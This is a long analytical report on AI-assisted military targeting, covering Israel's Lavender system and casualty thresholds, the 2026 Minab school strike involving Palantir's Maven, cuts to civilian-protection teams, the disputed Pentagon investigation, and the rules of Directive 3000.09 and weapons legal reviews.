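Several decisions in Abraham's account had nothing to do with Lavender's accuracy. In earlier wars, his sources said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army began to treat every member of Hamas's military wing this way. It preferred to strike suspects at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. For junior suspects it preferred unguided bombs, which were cheaper but could destroy a whole building. Two sources said that officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. On several occasions, the army authorised more than 100 for a senior commander.

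The IDF replied that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that aircraft systems help pilots release them precisely and that most of its munitions were guided. The Washington Times (2024) quoted a military spokesman who denied that anyone was "automatically approved for attack with an expected 15-20 casualties".

The argument over these numbers resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor presented their documentary *NAZA* at the Venice Film Festival. The title is the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, who again spoke anonymously. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that officers described an AI-assisted system that used data from thousands of hacked phones.

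The military gave a ten-page response to the film on 1 October. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) reports the military's claim that the film had misunderstood the casualty thresholds. According to the military, the thresholds determined how senior an officer had to be to approve a strike, and that officer could still refuse. It denied that a threshold of 200 had ever existed and said the real ones were "much lower", but did not disclose them. Both sides now agree that commanders worked with numerical thresholds but disagree about how they used them.

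In The Times of Israel's *The airstrikes we canceled*, an Israeli reservist who helped plan air strikes supports the military's version. He calls the casualty estimate "a brake" and says that a high number led planners to choose a smaller bomb, wait or cancel. Both descriptions could be true. If a strike expected to kill 25 civilians needs a general's approval, a less senior officer may still be able to approve one expected to kill 15. Whether the threshold restrained strikes at that lower level depends on how often the officer refused them. The reservist says that many strikes were called off, but the refusal rate at each level would be much better evidence.

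The timing also helps separate the effect of the rules from that of the software. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) recounts a separate investigation that drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in attacks on a much wider range of targets, including low-ranking fighters. The order came about two weeks before the army reportedly adopted Lavender's lists wholesale, and it would have applied equally to targets that analysts had identified by hand.

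Other claims in the film have weaker support. One witness said commanders had approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians, which the military denies. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film offers no other evidence for this and that its directors did not ask the military for comment. The Guardian, which produced the film, told Jewish Telegraphic Agency that it had used leaked classified documents and that some witnesses had taken part in final approvals. It added that The New York Times, The Washington Post and the Associated Press had confirmed the use of AI-driven systems and the loosening of safeguards. Formosa Deportiva's *NAZA review* says that the film mentions a permitted error rate of 15 per cent, but does not explain what the figure measures. The error rates and the 20-second approvals still rest mainly on anonymous testimony.

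Political leaders also pressed for more bombing. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel argues that AI closed the gap and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions. But he also quotes Netanyahu as saying, "I don't care about targets." A government that held this view might have bombed as heavily without the software. Ben Daniel also cites a UN satellite analysis which found that by July 2025 the war had damaged or destroyed about 78 per cent of Gaza's buildings, but such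 totals cannot show how much of the damage was due to one program.

A hypothetical example shows how much the rules can matter. An army strikes 1,000 marked men at home, 10 per cent of them wrongly marked, and each strike kills the man and four civilians with him. The strikes on the 900 correctly marked men kill 3,600 civilians, and the strikes on the other 100 kill 500, including the wrongly marked men themselves. A perfect classifier would prevent those 500 deaths, about 12 per cent of the total. Suppose the army instead keeps the faulty classifier, with the same 100 errors, but attacks the men only away from home, where every two strikes kill one bystander on average. Civilian deaths then fall from 4,100 to 600, including the 100 wrongly marked men.

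## The Minab school strike of 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American intelligence had identified the site as a military compound years earlier, and nobody corrected the entry after part of the compound became a school. The wrong label in Minab came from people, whereas Abraham's sources described software that labelled people in Gaza as militants and officers who hardly checked it.

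The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Outsiders know of its findings only through unnamed officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg News investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It draws on officials directly involved in the inquiry, who said there were limits on what they could share. Other anonymous officials have spoken to CNN. The two accounts are largely consistent, but nobody outside the government can compare them with the Pentagon's report.

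The death toll is also uncertain. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, lists 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Iranian state media gave 168, and Senator Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, gave at least 175 in his office's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*. EFE counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

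### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The naval base on the other side was less than 100 yards away. The walls and separate entrances appear to have been complete by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

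The officials told Bloomberg that some American analysts had noticed the changes. In 2019 one of them recorded remarks about the site in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The case resembles the hypothetical clinic whose new address never reached the no-strike list, although here an analyst had recorded the change.

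In late February 2026, Pentagon planners had to choose strikes that would paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority for Central Command, which carried out the attack. Staff entered the Minab site, under its old label, into a program called Maven Smart System along with other possible targets, and the site was recommended as a target for the first day. It is unclear how much of that recommendation came from the software and how much from the people using it.

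American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets in past conflicts, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes. No civilian-protection team reviewed the Minab site.

The site still had to pass through the rest of the kill chain, which traditionally involves imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews as well as intelligence analysts. Officials have not said publicly what each of these people looked at. If they all relied on the same database entry, their reviews were not independent, and adding another review would have achieved little.

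An up-to-date no-strike list might also have protected the school. Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), an advocacy article, reports that in March more than 40 senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether a no-strike list had existed before the operation and received no substantive reply. Vetting by intelligence agencies would have been a poor safeguard here, because it is optional and commanders have no reason to request it for an old entry that nobody has questioned.

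### What staff expected of Maven

Maven, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs to help commanders with tasks from targeting to command and control. The Pentagon has rapidly extended its use over the past year, and it now comes between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review.

The officials said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. They expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets, though it isn't clear why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but said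 that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

Palantir and the officials could both be right, because software can work as specified while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. This would be the less studied kind of automation bias, and it is harder for a reviewer to notice. A wrong recommendation appears on the screen, where someone may object to it, but the absence of a warning looks the same whether or not the software has checked a record.

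Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir. Some of them work inside Central Command's headquarters in Florida, where they keep the software running. The Pentagon's report might show whether it was anyone's job to tell users what Maven did not check.

Maven can explain only part of the strike. People gave it the wrong label, and a planner working from a paper list would have received the same one. The time Maven saved was not necessarily time that staff had spent checking targets. Staff used to spend part of their hours on target lists assessing how each target served the aims of the operation, and someone can do that carefully without discovering that a naval facility is now a school. The stronger criticism is that Maven may have made a very long list practical without a matching increase in the number of people who could verify it.

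After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. That suggests the check was technically possible, but its value depends on how much it misses and how people respond to it. Staff now have more reason to expect a warning, so they may be less likely to look for errors themselves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets have outdated records, and staff checking for themselves find 12, leaving eight. If staff stop looking and rely on the software, five remain if it finds 15, but 12 remain if it finds only eight, which is worse than before.

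The software can also only compare information it receives, and the analyst's 2019 remarks were in a separate system. Unless the new functions can read that system or examine recent images, they might find no inconsistency in a record like Minab's.

### The civilian-protection teams

The Biden administration expanded the staff of the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams after the Kabul strike of 2021. Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut their combined staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one.

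Such a team maps the civilian surroundings of a target, assesses who is likely to be there and works out less dangerous ways to strike. Its review therefore draws on information about the neighbourhood as well as the target's file. At Minab, that information might have included the pitch, the painted walls or the 403 children who attended the school.

The officials blamed the missing review partly on the cuts and partly on a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations. Restoring the staff alone would not have reversed that decision. The review had become routine in recent years but was not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times notes that it might not have raised doubts about the site.

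By a rough calculation, the cuts could have ruled out a quick check of every target. If comparing a site with a recent satellite image takes 15 minutes, ten people working ten-hour days could check 1,000 sites in two and a half days, while one person would need 25. The old team could perhaps have done this in the last days of February, if commanders had asked for it and supplied the list in time. Even the old team could have fully reviewed only a selection of the targets, since at an assumed five hours each, ten people would need 50 days to review all 1,000.

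Members of Congress had raised the cuts within two weeks of the strike. Truthout reports that more than 150 House members wrote to Hegseth in March about the dismantling of civilian protection and the firing of senior military lawyers. In May the Pentagon's inspector general raised concerns about the department's handling of civilian harm. The cuts then featured in a resolution to impeach Hegseth, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* (2026) reports that the House blocked it on 10 November by 211 votes to 204. Hegseth said the resolution would punish soldiers and civilian leaders for carrying out lawful operations. The vote settled little about Minab, because the resolution contained eight counts and also covered Yemen and Venezuela.

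### Old data and a compressed schedule

If the database had listed the building as a school, planners would presumably never have proposed it as a target, and the speed of the planning would not have mattered. The outdated entry was therefore the most basic of the failures. It was also the most predictable, because a correct record can become wrong when a building's use changes and nobody updates the entry. Suppose 0.2 per cent of the military sites in a database pass into civilian use each year. After nine years without updates, about 18 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong. An armed force that plans to strike 1,000 sites at once should therefore expect some such errors and look for them.

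Connecting the two intelligence systems would have helped only if someone had acted on the analyst's remarks. Those remarks concerned modifications to the site, and a hurried reader might not have concluded that children now studied there. A better safeguard would require someone to check a recent image before adding a building to a target list if its use was last confirmed several years earlier.

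The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran. Unnamed officials told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If they are right, the database error was a latent condition that somebody had pointed out, and commanders chose to go ahead anyway under schedule pressure.

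That schedule had a military reason. An opening attack can destroy missile launchers and catch commanders who will have moved by the next day. But a two-storey building does not move, so if Central Command could not verify every fixed site in time, it could have struck the doubtful ones later, although this would have given anyone inside a chance to leave. The pace explains why nobody looked again in February 2026, but not why the entry had been wrong for about nine years.

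The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to fix first. Those who blame Maven want better software or more sceptical users, and those who blame Hegseth's cuts want the teams restored. A required check of recent imagery for every fixed target would have addressed the error at Minab more directly than either remedy, as long as commanders could not waive it to meet a deadline. The check would also have needed enough analysts, so staffing would still have mattered. As in Kabul, a machine deciding alone would have started from the same wrong information.

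### The internal investigation and the UN mission

On 17 September 2026 the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its own findings on the strike. The UN Human Rights Council set up this group of experts in 2022, and the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain chairs it.

| | Pentagon investigation, as unnamed officials describe it | UN mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducted it | A general from outside Central Command, who submitted the findings to Central Command | Independent experts reporting to the Human Rights Council |
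| What went wrong | Old intelligence, compressed planning, over-reliance on AI and no civilian-protection review | The United States failed to verify that the building was a military target |
| Legal conclusion | None disclosed | Reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime |
| Status in December 2026 | Unpublished | Public, but not binding |

Both inquiries treat the school as a building that American forces chose to hit. The UN experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the neighbouring base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They also found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

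The UN report and Bloomberg's account differ on one fact. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN report says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The officials cited by Bloomberg describe an old label on a facility and do not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true, because a tip about a commander could have moved a mislabelled building up the target list, but only the Pentagon's files could show whether it did.

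The inquiries differ most over how to judge the mistake. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack, because American forces aimed at a particular building without establishing that it was a lawful target. Anzalone (2026) opens *UN Report*, an article for the news site Antiwar.com, by saying that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. Readers could take this to mean that American commanders knew it was a school. The passages Anzalone quotes make the narrower claim that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission argues that American forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway.

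Awareness of the risk separates recklessness from the honest mistakes that the law of armed conflict tolerates. The analyst's 2019 note is weak evidence of awareness, because the people choosing targets may never have seen it. The warnings that CNN reported would be stronger evidence, especially if they mentioned Minab or the Revolutionary Guard's naval sites. A general warning that some records are old is less damning, though a commander who receives one and then skips verification can hardly claim to have done everything feasible. To convict anyone, a prosecutor would also have to show what that person knew, but the mission's finding concerns the United States as a whole. The internal investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so their report may contain that evidence.

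The mission reached the same legal conclusion about an attack that day on a sports centre in Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out.

American officials responded mostly by criticizing the Human Rights Council. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that the council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, citing the Trump administration's withdrawal from the council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. The Pentagon declined to comment. The mission had also accused Iran's authorities of crimes against humanity in their crackdown on protesters, which makes it harder to dismiss the report as one-sided.

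President Trump's statements about the strike have changed. He first blamed Iran, and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawk missiles, which it is not known to possess. In June he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible.

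### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Five days later a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The general leading the investigation submitted the findings to Central Command in April. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the school's destruction to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives, and promised transparency. By June the Pentagon was considering whether to classify the findings, according to an NBC report that Reader Supported News reposted as *Pentagon*.

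The Pentagon attributes the delay to a continuing investigation. An official told CNN that it needed to look further into the causes because the mistakes went back years. That is plausible for an error that began in 2017 or earlier, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the congressional elections of 3 November at the earliest. On 27 November, after the elections, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions. After the Kabul strike, by contrast, Central Command admitted its mistake within three weeks.

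Secrecy inside the armed forces may do more immediate harm. Central Command completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week of the strike. In the usual third stage, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review everything known about an attack. As of early July nobody had ordered that review, according to CNN's sources. One source said it could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon feared a repeat of June 2025, when an assessment by the agency undercut Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job.

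CNN's sources also said that Central Command had limited access to the investigators' interviews to a few officers, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used the information. Combat assessment is supposed to correct the records before the next attack. If officers choosing targets in June did not know how the Minab entry had gone wrong in February, they could have repeated the error with another site. More incidents of civilian casualties followed in later months, but there is no public evidence that any had the same cause.

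On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators gave the Pentagon a week to finish the investigation and hand over the complete report, an unclassified version for the public and a plan to prevent a recurrence, according to Senator Schiff's office (2026). The deadline passed without a release. On 8 October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth again.

Members of Congress have also put demands into the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets Pentagon policy. The Senate committee's version would withhold much of the travel money for the defense secretary's office until Hegseth submits unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including the one on Minab, according to an Associated Press story carried by WOKV. In the House Armed Services Committee's version, a provision by Representative Sara Jacobs would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within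 30 days of completion. That version has no matching cut to travel money (The Washington Times, 2026). The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026).

The Jacobs provision has an obvious weakness, because its 30 days begin when the report is complete and the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on. The Senate version penalises delay even if the Pentagon says the investigation is still open, but a department may be willing to accept the penalty. Last year's defence legislation provided for a 25 per cent cut in Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over videos of attacks on alleged drug-smuggling boats, and this year's Senate bill again requires unedited videos of boat strikes. Giving Congress an unredacted report would also not make it public, since much of it is likely to be classified.

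Neither demand had become law by early December 2026. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain in mid-November, mainly because of disputes over total defence spending and Iran. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with the Pentagon's funding. Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that lawmakers were still arguing over the bill when Hegseth appealed for a larger budget in the first week of December. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December.

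The elections may matter more than the bill. Democrats won both chambers and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A committee's majority can issue subpoenas, so the members who have been writing letters will be able to demand the report. The administration could still resist or hand it over only in classified form.

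Victims' families are also seeking compensation from the United States in an Iranian civil court, which held its first hearing in Tehran in late November but is unlikely to obtain American military records. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties for 2025 recorded 153 civilians killed in three American strikes in Yemen, and the next edition should cover Minab. A casualty count would not explain how the school became a target, and the Senate bill also requests the full investigations of two cases in Yemen.

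## Government regulation: the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Unlike an investigation such as the one into Minab, which can only explain a strike after it happens, regulation can apply years earlier, when officials may still refuse to develop or buy a weapon. The best-known rule of this kind is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A January 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

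The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive excludes mines, unarmed platforms, cyber weapons, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example with a laser.

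### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected this misreading of the 2012 version, which neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version does neither. A Pentagon official who says that a human is always in the loop is describing current practice, which the department could change without violating the directive.

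American officials chose the word "judgment" deliberately. Many other governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". West (2024) traces that phrase to talks in Geneva in 2014 in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. The United States answered in a 2018 paper that someone can have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly. It wanted people to exercise judgment over how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and it argued that no fixed amount of judgment suits every weapon and every kind of fighting. On this view, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area has exercised judgment, even if nobody looks at the individual vehicles it attacks there.

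Some of the supporting requirements are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. It must also pass realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat it. West cites the scholar Heather Roff, who derives two duties from the requirement for human judgment. People who deploy a weapon must understand how it will behave in realistic conditions, and somebody must have tested it well enough for them to know.

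The directive never defines what level of human judgment is "appropriate". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called this a missed opportunity, because the 2012 version had been just as unclear. The directive also requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it gives no tolerable error rate, so officials have to set one for each weapon.

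### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

The directive's strictest requirement is a senior review, which an autonomous weapon must pass twice unless it is exempt. Three officials must approve the weapon each time, so any one of them can stop it.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
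| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Controls, training and procedures have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |
| Later changes | New review if the weapon, its targets or its surroundings will differ substantially | The same, plus a system for monitoring changes in use |

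A working group prepares the reviews. It includes the department's lawyers, testers and AI officials, and all its members are federal employees or serving officers.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though they still have to go through testing, legal review and the ordinary process for buying weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to act autonomously;
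- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment and an operator supervises them;
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

Defensive weapons are exempt because a crew may have no time to approve each shot at a swarm of incoming missiles. But the exemption seems to cover Patriot's automatic mode, and it relies on the kind of supervision that Hawley found people do badly. A newer defensive weapon is Bullfrog, which the Marine Corps selected in July 2026. It detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. If a marine has to choose each drone, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need review by the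 three senior officials. If it chooses its own targets while a marine watches, it would probably still be exempt from that review when it defends a base with people on it.

The directive also lets any of the reviewing officials ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review, and nobody can waive the law of war. But the directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the department to publish waivers. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticised the waiver and the lack of transparency around it.

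### One weapon's path through the review

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that can fly to a patch of desert, search it for up to 40 minutes and dive into the first mobile missile launcher of a particular model that it finds. The operator chooses the patch and the model, but not the individual launcher. Under the directive, a vehicle model is too general to count as a specific group of targets, so the drone is autonomous. No exemption applies because the drone is lethal and is used to attack rather than defend.

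Before development, the Army has to show the three officials that a commander will be able to set the search area and the time limit, and that the drone will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot stay within them. The Army also needs a test plan and a preliminary legal opinion. A few years later, it returns with test results showing that the drone finds launchers reliably but mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher.

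Whether that is acceptable depends on where the drone will fly. Assuming the risk is the same and independent for each lorry, a drone that meets ten lorries and no launcher in the desert has about a 5 per cent chance of attacking one of them. On the edge of a city, where it might meet 400 lorries, the chance is about 87 per cent. The officials could reasonably approve the drone for the desert and refuse it for the city. If the Army later wanted to use it near a city, it would need a new review, because the surroundings would differ substantially from those the officials had approved.

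Regulation works well here, but it depends on the Army recognising that a change is substantial. When a service asks, the working group advises on whether a weapon needs review.

The Army could also avoid the senior review by removing the automatic mode and requiring an operator to pick out each launcher on a screen. The drone would then be semi-autonomous, even if the airframe and most of the software stayed the same. This may be a real improvement if the operator gets a clear image and enough time. In other cases, only the rules differ. Tan notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Combatant commanders may not use such a weapon autonomously without approval, but no physical limit would stop them from breaking that rule in an emergency.

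### Why a program like Maven falls outside

Suppose the Army buys a program that searches satellite images and intelligence reports for missile launchers, ranks them and sends a list to headquarters. Officers approve the list, and crews attack the launchers with ordinary guided missiles. The program may mistake a lorry for a launcher, but the directive doesn't apply to it because it is not a weapon system.

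The directive mentions software that draws an operator's attention to possible targets or ranks the ones he has selected. It treats these as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, provided the operator still chooses what to attack. A lawyer could argue that a program closely connected to a missile is part of the weapon, but the combination would still be semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from senior review. Maven is further from the definition because it supports many kinds of work besides targeting. Extending the word "weapon" to cover it would achieve little unless the Pentagon also changed the exemption.

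The directive also has a narrow purpose, which is to prevent unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The missiles at Minab apparently hit the building that planners had chosen, but the planners were mistaken about what it was. Even the strictest review of the missile would not have found the outdated database entry.

Targeting doctrine governs how officers may use a target list like Maven's. According to NDTV, the unpublished revision of April 2026 acknowledges that AI-enhanced decisions raise moral and legal dilemmas and need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply any. It also suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A program that recommends targets therefore gets less scrutiny before use than the hypothetical drone, although one mistake in its data can send many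 missiles to the wrong places.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. The United States has still reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

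Few states seem to take the duty seriously. Published counts have usually found only around 20 states with a known review procedure, though others may review weapons without announcing it. Each state also reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the result secret, and Article 36 created no international body to check these reviews.

Legal review is easiest for a weapon whose effects stay the same. A lawyer can study a new bullet, decide whether it causes unnecessary suffering and expect the answer to hold for as long as the factory makes it. With software, the answer may depend on the training data, an update or where an army uses it. If a supplier updates a weapon's recognition software every month and a legal review takes ten weeks, two newer versions will exist by the time the lawyers finish. Reviewing every version would stop the monthly updates, including those that correct mistakes,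 but reviewing only the first would leave the software unreviewed for most of the weapon's working life.

A compromise is to agree in advance which changes require a new review, such as a new type of target, a different environment or a fall in measured accuracy. The programme office would then have to track its data and measure the software's performance after delivery. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested the Pentagon's main guidance for buying software by following an imaginary AI programme through its planning stage. They found weak or missing instructions on training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it and responding as its performance drifts. Other Pentagon documents fill some of these gaps, but each programme office has to find and interpret them. The study concerned purchasing rather than legal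 review, but lawyers also need a record of changes to reassess a system.

It is also unsettled whether a decision-support system counts as a means or method of warfare. A cautious state could review such a system anyway, since Article 36 does not prevent states from reviewing more than it requires.

The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive general law on AI, excludes systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company adapts a military image-recognition program for a civilian police force, the Act can apply to the police version, but regulating the army's version remains a matter for national governments.

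### The Barrier Removal Board

In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI Acceleration Strategy, which treats slow adoption as the main danger. It requires the armed forces to start using new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of release. According to War on the Rocks, the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements set by the department, but not those set by Congress in law.

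Directive 3000.09 and many of the testing rules that support it are non-statutory, so the board's power could in principle extend further than the directive's own waiver, which requires an urgent military reason and covers only the senior review. That doesn't mean the board has used its power in this way.

There is a good case for removing some barriers. A War on the Rocks commentary that is otherwise critical of the strategy calls much of this work long overdue. It reports that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while AI models may change every few weeks. A unit that waits that long receives outdated software, possibly with faults that the supplier has already corrected. The commentary objects that the Pentagon removed requirements faster than it built the capacity to evaluate what it was buying. In July the department missed its own deadline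 for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

The risk of waiving a requirement depends on what the requirement was for. If three offices each check the same security certificate, the board can drop two of the checks and lose little. But dropping the only test that includes civilian lorries could leave an error in how the program handles them undiscovered until the program is in use.

### Rewriting the directive and writing it into law

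President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Pentagon had 90 days to update the directive and must then review it every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum also makes commanders at every level personally accountable for preventing certain misuses of AI, such as unauthorised surveillance.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders can still read only the 2023 version.

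The order worried Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would protect American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he was also uneasy about the compressed schedule. But a revision need not weaken the directive, and Tan wants the Pentagon to use it to tighten definitions that fit new weapons poorly.

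Congress has meanwhile considered putting the main rules into law. War on the Rocks places the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 in the same push for rapid adoption as the strategy. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 is more mixed. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, but it would also turn the directive's senior review into a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require weapons to have:

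- supervision by human operators, and a way to intervene or end an attack;
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid using AI or autonomy to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

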